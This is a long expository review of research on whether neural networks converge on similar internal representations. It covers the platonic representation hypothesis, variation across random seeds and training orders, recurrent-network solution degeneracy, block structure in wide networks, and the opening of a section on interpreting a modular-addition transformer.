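Sophia Koepke and three co-authors raised a different objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the other vehicles because nothing closer is available, so a vision model and a language model can agree without having much in common. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick out cars photographed from the same angle while the language model picks out captions about the same make of car. Their choices would then no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

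To test this, they kept the original 1,024 images and captions but looked for their neighbours in larger collections. They compared DINOv2 with a 3-billion-weight version of OpenLLaMA.

| Collection | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the collection of 15 million, fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-copies that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. The score is still hundreds of times higher than chance, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale.

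With one neighbour, the scores between two vision models or two language models fell by at most a factor of two as the collection grew to a million pairs, while the score between vision and language models fell by a factor of fifty. So the test becoming harder for all models doesn't fully explain the drop between vision and language. Koepke and colleagues found the same drop with other models, with layers chosen afresh for each collection, and with new captions of about 500 words. The longer captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

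The score stays about the same, however, if the number of neighbours, k, is always one hundredth of the collection, which is 10 for 1,024 pairs and 10,000 for a million. Among a million pairs, better language models still agree noticeably more with DINOv2 when k is 10,000, but they no longer do when k is 10.

Koepke and colleagues call the "local" agreement that survived calibration coarse because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection, and the nearest 1 per cent of Wikipedia images to a car is roughly the category of vehicles. They think the neighbour score, which survived calibration, and the CKA trend, which did not, both mainly measure agreement about broad categories.

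Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the drop is an effect of scale. If two maps of a forest each place every tree about a metre from its true position, they will agree on nearly every tree's nearest neighbour when the trees are fifty metres apart. They will agree on almost none when the trees are saplings ten centimetres apart, although the maps are just as accurate. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that the number of neighbours that change depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood when we go from one network to the other. In a larger collection, that boundary is closer in. When they set k in proportion to the size of the collection, the scores were nearly stable.

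The two groups agree about the arithmetic, since Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger collection tests finer detail. Collection size does not explain why pairs of vision models do so much better than vision-language pairs, unless the vision models' maps differ less from each other. That would mean that models of the same modality agree in more detail than models of different modalities.

Shi and colleagues also conjecture that, as the collection grows without limit, the score at a fixed k approaches 1 if nearby distances in the two networks match up to a local change of scale, and 0 if one network separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. A score near 0 is likely when images are compared with captions, because two photographs of the same car from different angles can have identical captions. A fall towards zero may then reflect missing information as much as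 a difference in how the two networks organise information.

### What longer captions leave unexplained

Koepke and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They had another model write captions of different lengths, then compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between two vision models. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but not beyond that. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, so the captions contained detail that the language models represented consistently.

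At the longest lengths, vision and language models agreed 83 to 92 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other according to CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent as much according to RSA. The two scores differ because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the items vary most. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. Each model ordered the items consistently along the weaker directions, but the vision and language models ordered them differently.

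Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare the models to animals with different senses. A bat senses echoes and a tick senses differences in temperature, so the worlds they perceive overlap only partly.

One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. When the images all came from a single ImageNet category, such as a breed of spaniel, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level among vision models, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for the whole collection. Vision models may agree less with each other on such fine comparisons, which would make a high percentage easier to reach. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the disagreement only to fine detail. Even a 500-word caption may also leave out many of the shadows and textures that a vision model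 uses.

The paired data also affect the score because one image can have many good captions and one caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added up to eleven captions per image, or twelve images per caption, the usual neighbour scores fell even though the models were the same. They treat this drop as a flaw in the test, not as evidence against alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the alignment.

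### Recent language models

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones, and looked closely at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest language model in the original study, on at least one of their benchmarks. They fitted a straight line to the original models and used R² to measure how well it predicted the newer ones. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

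On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing to rise along the old trend line, whose R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. Leaving out models with extra training to follow instructions or reason step by step did not change this. The old trend partly continued on two tests closer to the original measure, common-sense sentence completion and predicting Wikipedia text, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

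What counts as capability therefore matters. Predicting text well may depend on knowing which things go together in the world, and a vision model can learn much of that from images. Solving logic puzzles may require little of that knowledge. The levelling-off could also come from the vision model, since a fixed one may limit the agreement as the small video models did. Koepke and colleagues found the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not improve the vision and language models together.

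Koepke and colleagues also compared language models with video and audio models, more briefly. In both cases, agreement on a fixed number of nearest neighbours fell as the collection grew to 100,000 items, while agreement on the nearest 1% of items stayed stable. Better language models agreed slightly more with a video model but no more with an audio model. Koepke and colleagues suggest that short audio captions may limit what any language model can do with them.

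### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared local neighbours with global distances, so their comparison changed both the scale and the type of information measured. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two changes. They wanted a global measure that, like the neighbour score, records which items go together but not the distances between them.

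To compare structure beyond local neighbourhoods, You and colleagues used a minimum spanning tree, which links all the items into one network with the smallest possible total length. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. They conclude that convergence extends to this wider structure.

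They then asked for agreement on distances too. Each link or neighbour that both models share counts for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances, and t sets how much difference the test tolerates. If the lengths are 0.50 and 0.55, the link counts for 0.91 when t is 1 and for less than 0.0001 when t is 0.01. The trend with size flattened as t decreased, both for neighbours and for trees, and the researchers found the same pattern with video and text. They see this as evidence that models share relations but not geometry. However, at t = 0.01 even a difference of 1 per cent in length reduces a link's value to 0.37. Few pairs of separately trained networks would do well on such a test, so it matters how two vision models score at the same setting.

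Shi and colleagues question whether the tree is a global measure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise we could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one. On the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these grew with model size.

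Vision and language models may still agree on the distances between whole concepts. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and it does the same for each category in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto the other's, even for words not used to fit it. Rotations preserve distances, so the distances between directions approximately match in the two models. But this comparison covers words and categories, not individual photographs, and Koepke and colleagues would also expect models to arrange categories similarly.

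### What would settle the disagreement

Hardly anyone disputes that rough neighbourhoods in vision and language models match far more often than chance would predict, or that this match improved with capability among the models in the 2024 experiment. Researchers disagree about how much further the similarity goes and whether it is still increasing.

Huh and colleagues predicted a limit when captions omit information, so low scores on short Wikipedia captions are unsurprising. They have a weaker answer to the ImageNet results, where adding more words stopped helping, and to the flat trend on reasoning tests. The neighbour trend that Gröger and colleagues found survived a correction that could have removed it. But their neighbourhoods covered only the nearest 1 per cent of a small collection, so their results don't show whether the models agree on distinctions finer than a category. Koepke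 and colleagues showed that existing models mostly don't, but their evidence doesn't rule out finer agreement if both models improve.

A better experiment would choose the layers in advance, which would avoid the dispute about calibrating a maximum over layers. It would use detailed captions and measure agreement at several scales, from the nearest hundredth of a large collection to the nearest millionth. Agreement between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models would serve as a reference. The experiment would also increase the capability of the vision and language models together. If agreement at the finest scales rose towards the level found between models of the same modality, that would support the platonic hypothesis. If it rose only at the coarse scales, the models would be converging on categories but still arranging the items within each category differently.

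Even this would not separate capability from size, because the better language models in the 2024 experiment were mostly the larger ones. Nobody has yet reported the comparison with size held fixed. The recent models improved a great deal on reasoning tests, but their internals did not become more similar to DINOv2's. This suggests that language models can improve in at least one kind of capability without their internals becoming more like those of a vision model.

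## Repeated training: how networks with the same task and data differ

The models in the surveys differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely say what makes two of them alike. They can avoid this problem by training the same design several times on the same data and changing only the random seed. Researchers have also kept the starting weights fixed and changed only the order of the training data.

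### Ten runs of one image network

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained a nine-layer image network ten times, each time from different random starting weights. The ten networks learned from the same small photographs in the same order, and each labelled between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

The researchers compared the copies by RSA on 1,000 test photographs, which give 499,500 distances per layer. They squared the correlation and called the result consistency, the share of the variation in one network's distances that another network's distances account for. The first layers were almost the same in every copy. Consistency then fell with depth, to 44 per cent at the last layer (a correlation of about 0.67). In a seven-layer design it fell to 71 per cent. In AlexNet, a larger network trained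 on ImageNet, it fell to 62 per cent at the sixth layer but was 84 per cent just before the output. Changing the starting weights altered the internals about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same categories.

Some of this drop depends on the measure. Consistency at the last layer of the nine-layer network was 44 per cent with correlation distances and 74 per cent with straight-line distances. But straight-line distances can hide differences, because they partly reflect how strongly a photograph activates the whole layer.

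Most of the disagreement was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average activations for each of the ten categories, consistency rose to 88 per cent. Averaging alone does not explain the rise, since averages over randomly chosen groups of photographs agreed less well. The copies therefore placed cats and lorries at similar distances from each other, but differed in which cats they placed close together. The training labels specified neither arrangement, because training only rewarded the network for telling the categories apart. The agreement about categories must come from something else the copies shared, most likely the look of the photographs.

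The copies were most alike after their first pass through the training data and became less alike as their accuracy improved (the correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.91). This is the opposite of what we would expect if getting better at a task pushed networks towards one solution. However, the platonic representation hypothesis is about finished networks of different capability, not stages of one training run. Networks that have learned very little may also resemble each other for uninteresting reasons.

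Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists to treat networks like participants in an experiment and draw conclusions from groups of them. Later researchers have not always had several copies of each network to compare. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks with recordings from a visual area in monkeys, using the only available copy of each network. It argues that this matters little because AlexNet's third layer best predicted the recordings, and consistency between copies was above 95 per cent in that layer.

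*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used five seeds for each training method. In early visual areas, scores for similarity to the brain had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.006 across seeds, while the gap between an untrained network and a normally trained one was 0.031 in the earliest area. This small variation is compatible with the 2020 result, because two networks can resemble a brain equally well and still differ from each other.

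### What the order of training leaves behind

Two networks that learn the same stages in opposite orders may differ merely because they finished on different material. To address this, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, added a long final stage that was the same for both. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of networks, each pair with its own seed. The two networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same batches.

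The networks are tiny by current standards. They have two layers that scan the image for small patterns, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer, which comes to about 420,000 weights. The representation-history score uses the second and third of these layers:

H = 1 − (CKA at the second layer + CKA at the third layer) / 2

Mutlu calculated it from the activations for 2,000 test images, 200 of each digit. It is 0 if the two networks have a CKA of 1 at both layers.

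A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 weight updates, or about 26 passes through the common images. When matched, these pairs had a mean history score of 0.139 (95 per cent interval 0.127 to 0.153), equivalent to an average CKA of 0.861. The two networks in a pair made different predictions on about 3 per cent of items.

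After 10,000 updates, networks trained on the two orders averaged 98.6 and 98.5 per cent accuracy across all 20 pairs, and their predictions differed on 2.7 per cent of images. Two networks can differ on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, and their error rates add up to 2.9 per cent. So if Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the disagreement was close to its maximum, and the two networks were rarely wrong on the same image.

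The effect does not depend on splitting the digits into two groups. In five more pairs, both stages used all ten digits but one stage showed them rotated by 90 degrees, and the score at the matching point was 0.162. A simple program trained on 500 examples per digit could read the digits almost equally well from either network's third layer, so neither network had lost information that the other kept. With only 25 examples per digit, the network that had learned 0 to 4 first had an advantage of about one percentage point, although this could be chance.

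Mutlu extended the common training to 50,000 updates in five pairs to see whether longer training would remove the difference. The mean score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.163 at 25,000 and 0.190 at 50,000. Five pairs are too few to show that the gap grows, and Mutlu doesn't claim that it does, but it didn't shrink. This is likely because both networks already got nearly every image right, so the remaining errors changed them little.

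Mutlu trained without weight decay. In the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, weight decay gave all the best solutions the same distances. Adding weight decay to the common stage may therefore be a better test of whether the gap can close than more updates of the same kind.

Mutlu found one change that reduced the gap. The networks' function f replaces negative numbers with zero, and a unit that outputs zero for every image receives no further corrections. When f instead multiplied negative numbers by 0.01, the score after 50,000 updates was 0.115 rather than 0.155. The score was lower in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual tests.

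The main weakness is that no control pair learned the stages in the same order from different seeds, so we can't tell whether 0.139 is large. For comparison, *FlowGenesis* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.870 to 0.906 between seeds, a gap of 0.09 to 0.13, for small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The comparison is loose because these networks have a different architecture and change their number of units during training, but it suggests that reversing the training order changes a network about as much as choosing a new seed.

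Traces of training order also appear in language models. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that received extra training in six stages. In each of four runs, the model's average activations for the material from the six stages lay along a straight line, in the order of training.

### Runs that develop in the same way

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained networks repeatedly and found, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, that they learn to classify the examples in a dataset in a similar order. The order is most similar among networks with the same architecture, but networks with different architectures also begin with the same examples, and more powerful networks may then learn others.

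*When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) measures agreement by training five networks and dividing the number of images that all five get right by the number that at least one gets right. If each network got a random half of the images right, the ratio would be about 0.03. Real networks agree much more than their accuracy alone requires. But Hacohen and colleagues built artificial datasets on which the common learning order disappeared, so it comes from the structure of natural data and not from training as such.

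van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for language models. They trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, changing both the starting weights and the order of the text. At every size, most learning took place over the same stretch of training, and simple programs could read about the same amount of grammatical and other linguistic information from the activations of every seed. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size.

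The seeds nevertheless gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement on multiple-choice tests by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as with four equally popular options, two models trained from different seeds would then choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Kappa had been higher, at about 0.7, early in training, and the researchers suspect that the models were then all choosing the same wrong default answer. The ten image networks also agreed early in training, and this result is a good reason not to read much into that agreement.

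In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) take the closest look at how internal structure develops across seeds. They studied four runs of a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words. They slightly disturbed the weights of each head and recorded, for every predicted word or piece of a word, whether the disturbances that harmed the model overall also tended to harm that prediction. This gave 16 numbers per prediction, which they drew as a point on a two-dimensional map.

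The four maps looked very similar at the end of training. Word beginnings, word endings and repeated phrases occupied the same regions in each, and all four had a protruding cluster of spaces that follow other spaces, called the "spacing fin". The fin separated from the main body early in training in two runs but not in the other two, so the models did not all reach this arrangement in the same way.

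Different heads also became induction heads in different runs. Induction heads continue a repeated phrase, so that after "the cat" has appeared once, the next "the" makes "cat" more likely. Which head in a layer does this is unimportant, because swapping two heads in a layer does not change what the network computes. But two of the runs had two induction heads and the others had one. Relabelling cannot explain that difference, though it may depend on what researchers count as an induction head. The comparison of the maps is also limited, because Wang and colleagues judged it largely by eye and their method of drawing the maps can distort large distances.

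### Broad structure and fine detail

These results are compatible because they describe different levels. The runs are similar in which examples are easy, when learning takes place, how categories are arranged and which kinds of prediction the model treats alike, but they differ in the distances between individual photographs, the answers to individual questions and which heads do which jobs. Mehrer and colleagues found both similarity and difference in the same layer of the same ten networks, where consistency was 88 per cent for categories and 44 per cent for photographs.

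One explanation is that thousands of training examples bear on how animals differ from vehicles, so every run is pushed strongly and consistently to learn such distinctions. Hardly anything in the training depends on which of two cats is closer to a third, so chance differences in the starting weights and the order of the data can decide it. Consistent with this, Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that image networks with very different designs, tasks and data share a core set of dimensions but also have others peculiar to each network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, also recover only some of the same features from one seed to the next.

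Networks trained from different seeds can also keep their differences while responding in the same way to a change in training. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) follows image networks as researchers increasingly alter the training images, for example by adding noise. Three seeds began with different representations but moved along similar paths as the alterations increased. Differences between seeds may be smaller in very wide networks, since *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports that trained networks with different starting weights agree more closely, apart from rotation, as width increases.

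### Differences that appear on a new task

If seeds affected only fine detail, we could perhaps ignore them when predicting behaviour. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether seeds matter more than that, using 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never included a city's coordinates. The models' final errors were all within 5 per cent of each other.

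Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In training, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, with chance at 6 per cent. The original error hardly helped to identify the good models. Of the 27 with the lowest original error, only 2 were among the 15 best at the new task, about what a random choice would give.

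Yang and Park combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders and trained all 100 models. The best of the ten original combinations scored about 0.41, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other starting weights. Neither its starting weights nor its data order alone explained its high score.

To check whether the internals were responsible, the researchers trained weak models to imitate the fifth-layer activations of a strong one. This raised accuracy on the mixed questions to about 28 per cent, while imitating the strong model's outputs left it at about 7 per cent. The improvement was only partial, since models given the true coordinates in a separate version of the experiment reached about 90 per cent.

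In Simon's terms, the models were like bridges that carry ordinary traffic equally well, and the new task was the unusual load. Knowing the original task was enough to predict how the models would perform on it, but predicting their performance on the new task required knowing their internals. The same may be true of ordinary language models. Yang and Park taught invented facts to the ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model in *PolyPythias*, which then scored between 30 and 54 per cent on questions that combined two of those facts. They used only one seed for the further training in this comparison, so some of the spread could be due to chance in that training.

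## Experiments that vary task difficulty and network size

Researchers can train copies of a network that differ only in their random seed and measure how much their internals vary. To learn whether the internals of more capable networks vary less, researchers have to train several groups of copies, change one thing between groups, and compare the variety within each group. A more capable network has usually learned a harder task, has more units and fits its data better, so researchers need to vary these three factors separately.

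### Harder tasks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle with 3,400 recurrent networks. A recurrent network receives its input one moment at a time and feeds its activations back into itself:

new activations = tanh(W × old activations + U × input + b)

where W, U and b are trained weights and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of memory and movement.

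Each network learned one of four tasks. In the flip-flop task, an input is 0 except when it jumps to +1 or −1, and the output must hold the last nonzero value. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was larger. The other two tasks were to produce a wave of a requested frequency and to track a position from speed and direction.

Huang and colleagues mostly made a task harder by adding channels, so a network had to run several flip-flops at once or track a position in three dimensions instead of two. Every network in this comparison had 128 units, and they stopped training soon after the error fell below a level fixed for each task. Difficulty therefore rose while network size and fit to the training data stayed about the same. They trained 50 networks with different starting weights for each condition.

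They measured variety in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted a rule to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. If A and B are the rules of two networks, the distance between them is

smallest size of (A − C B C⁻¹), over all rotations and reflections C

Two networks whose activations go round a circle at the same speed follow the same rule, even if one circle is larger or lies in a different plane. To compare weights, the researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay, and recorded how much the 50 networks' errors varied.

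| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| How far training changes the internals | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Number of units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Harder tasks led to more similar dynamics in all four cases, which is good evidence for the contravariance principle at a fixed network size. Lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination, or requiring networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign, had the same effect. The result also held for another recurrent architecture on the wave task and for networks that predicted a chaotic system.

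The trend may be somewhat exaggerated. As a check, Huang and colleagues split each network's activity in two and measured the distance between the halves, which should be near zero. This distance was on average about a tenth of the distance between networks, so the networks do differ. But in the position task, the distance between halves fell from roughly 0.030 in two dimensions to 0.014 in three, so the measure itself may give smaller values on harder tasks.

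The internal representations, however, did not consistently become more similar on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues compared them with SVCCA, which discards the directions in which a layer's activations vary least and then finds the weighted sums of units in two networks that correlate best. They argue that SVCCA is a poor guide to recurrent networks because it treats every moment separately and ignores how one state leads to the next. Their argument is reasonable, but the platonic representation hypothesis is about representations, so the experiment supports it less than it supports Cao and Yamins's view.

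The result for weights is less surprising given that harder tasks pushed the weights further from their random starting values. Networks that start in different places and move further can end up further apart. Some of the distance between networks may also have no effect on their outputs. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a unit flips its activations but leaves the network's outputs unchanged, yet the weight measure counts the flipped network as different.

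Huang and colleagues then made training change the networks' internals more, while keeping the task and network size fixed. The networks' dynamics became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became larger and more varied, perhaps because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. So similar dynamics on familiar inputs do not guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The behavioural measure is also crude, because two networks can have the same total error but make different mistakes.

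### Fixed points that recur

An older experiment had already found that dynamics can be alike when geometry is not. A fixed point is a state that a recurrent network stays in when no new input arrives. Consider a single unit that computes

new = tanh(2 × old + 4 × input)

With an input of 0, the values 0.96, −0.96 and 0 each reproduce themselves. The unit settles at 0.96 or −0.96 but drifts away from 0 after any small disturbance, so it can store which of two signals came last. Changing the weight from 2 to 3 moves the stable values to about 0.995 and −0.995, but there are still two stable states with an unstable one between them.

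Three flip-flops need eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered values. In trained networks, these states lie roughly at the corners of a cube, with unstable points on the routes between them. Suppose one network's states form a perfect cube and another's form a box three times as long as it is wide and high. Both networks store the same eight memories and can move between them in the same way, but their CKA is only 0.70.

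In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the flip-flop task. The networks covered every combination of four recurrent designs, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight decay and 30 seeds. Similarity scores such as SVCCA grouped the networks by design and activation function. In one task, trained networks were more similar to untrained networks with the same activation function than to trained networks with a different one, so the scores reflected how the networks were built more than what they had learned.

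The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the flip-flop task, all the designs had very similar arrangements. However, the method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the flip-flop networks with an unusual number (fewer than a tenth), which makes the agreement look somewhat stronger. In a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, the arrangement still depended on the choice of f.

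These networks were all trained in the ordinary way, so the training procedure might favour fixed points even if the tasks don't require them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that a weighted sum of the earlier networks' activity could predict. The later networks solved the same tasks without stable fixed points, holding the information in changing patterns of activity. Some did better than the usual solution in difficult conditions they hadn't been trained on. The tasks therefore allow solutions that ordinary training rarely finds, which fits the idea that a bias towards simplicity produces much of the convergence.

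Ordinary training doesn't always arrive at one solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different dynamics. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) found two mechanisms among more than 35,000 networks that had to hold a signal through a delay. In one, activity drifts very slowly, and in the other it goes round a loop. Which one emerged depended on the structure of the task and on the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), copies trained on one task also developed several internal structures, although most runs produced a fairly independent group of units for the slowest rhythm.

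### Learning and memorising

A network can fit its training data without learning anything that applies to new data. For *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained five more on the same photographs with the labels randomly shuffled, using the same shuffled labels for all five. Both groups reached almost zero error on the training photographs, but the second group could do so only by memorising the label of each photograph.

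Morcos and colleagues compared layers with a relative of SVCCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity. Early layers were as similar among the networks that memorised as among those trained on true labels, probably because any network that handles photographs needs to detect edges. In later layers, the networks with true labels were clearly more alike, though they still differed noticeably from one another. The networks that memorised were as different from one another as they were from a network trained on the true labels, even though they had all learned the same list of answers.

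This result seems to conflict with the contravariance principle. Shuffled labels are presumably harder than true ones by Yamins and Nayebi's measure of difficulty, because the network has no pattern to exploit and needs more units. The principle therefore predicts that the networks that memorised would be more alike. A defender could reply that these networks solved their task only for the training photographs, and nothing constrained their responses to other pictures. Networks trained on true labels also did well on new photographs, which limits the possible solutions much more. On this view, the relevant kind of fit is performance across the whole range of inputs, not error on the training set.

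Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates. The networks' internals fell into five groups that matched their learning rates, although the networks all had similar training error and many reached similar accuracy on new photographs.

### Wider networks

Morcos and colleagues also changed the width of their networks, from a quarter of the usual number of units per layer to seven times as many. Wider networks were more alike, and the correlation between accuracy on new photographs and the distance between networks was −0.96. This correlation alone doesn't show that greater accuracy makes networks converge, because width increased along with accuracy and may have caused both the higher accuracy and the greater similarity.

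Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA. As they widened the layers, the CKA between separately trained networks approached 1, and it levelled off sooner in early layers than in later ones. Some of this similarity may not come from training, since untrained networks of the same design also become alike when they are wide enough. A high CKA can also reflect similarity along only a few directions. In the next-to-last layer, which had 64 units, two CIFAR-10 networks were similar mainly along about ten directions, the same as the number of categories, so they may have represented the categories similarly and much else differently.

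In the standard setup, training can change a wider network's internals less, leaving it more reliant on its random starting features. Huang and colleagues scaled the starting weights and learning rates to keep this change about constant, and compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units. With the task and training error also held fixed, the wider networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour, so size had an effect beyond how much training changed the internals.

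Without this adjustment, the trend reversed for dynamics in the flip-flop task. The internals of the widest networks changed much less during training, and the dynamics of these networks varied more. The random features would average out across seeds in an infinitely wide network, but these networks were evidently not wide enough for that.

### A block that differs in every run

Width can also make networks less alike. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to compare every pair of layers within an image network. In wide or deep networks, they found a "block structure", a long run of mostly later layers with almost identical representations. The block appeared with every seed, but its representations were unique to each network. Networks without a block were reasonably similar to one another, even when their widths and depths differed.

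Whether the block appears depends on the network's size relative to the amount of training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer photographs, the block appeared in narrower networks that had not shown it with more data. Inside the block, most of the variation in activations was along a single direction, which each layer passed on to the next.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces that direction to a small number of photographs that produced far larger activations than the rest. These photographs tended to share a simple property. The ones that strongly activated one network had blue backgrounds, while the ones that strongly activated another network of the same design, with a different seed, had white backgrounds. Solid blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second,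 and solid white images did the opposite.

A rough calculation shows how this affects CKA. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs have blue backgrounds and another 100 have white ones. Network A gives the blue ones enormous activations along one direction, and network B does the same with the white ones. CKA then depends almost entirely on that direction in each network. After subtracting averages, the squared correlation between "is blue" and "is white" is

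(−10 / 90)² ≈ 0.01

so the CKA between the networks is close to 0.01. Two layers inside the same network share one direction and score close to 1. The other 800 photographs could have nearly the same arrangement in both networks, and CKA would hardly register it. A neighbour score would, because most of their nearest neighbours would match.

The experiments support this mechanism. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the 10 per cent of photographs with the strongest effect from the comparison, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, excluding 1 per cent was enough. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the block, as expected if background colour causes it.

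The block seems to matter little for performance. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of its layers with little loss of accuracy, and penalizing the dominant direction removed the block without making the network worse on new photographs. Here the internals vary from run to run while the task still predicts most of what the network does. This also goes against a simple link between capability and convergence, since the wider and deeper networks were generally more accurate.

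Pretraining on other images also reduced the block and made separate runs more consistent. The earlier results on width can still be right, because width may make networks more alike until they become large relative to their training data. A survey that ranks networks only by size would therefore group together equally large networks trained on very different amounts of data, although only some of them might have a block.

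## Networks taken apart: algorithms, neurons and features

Similarity scores don't show the steps by which a network reaches its answers, so researchers also take trained networks apart and work out what the pieces do. They have done this thoroughly only for small networks on small tasks. One of the most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock.

### Numbers as angles

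Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 plus 5 is 14, and 14 minus 12 is 2. This is called addition modulo 12, and it works the same way for a clock with any number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, showing it less than a third of the possible sums. The network soon got those sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised a list. It began to answer the others correctly only much later in training.

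By then the network was treating numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, or two o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

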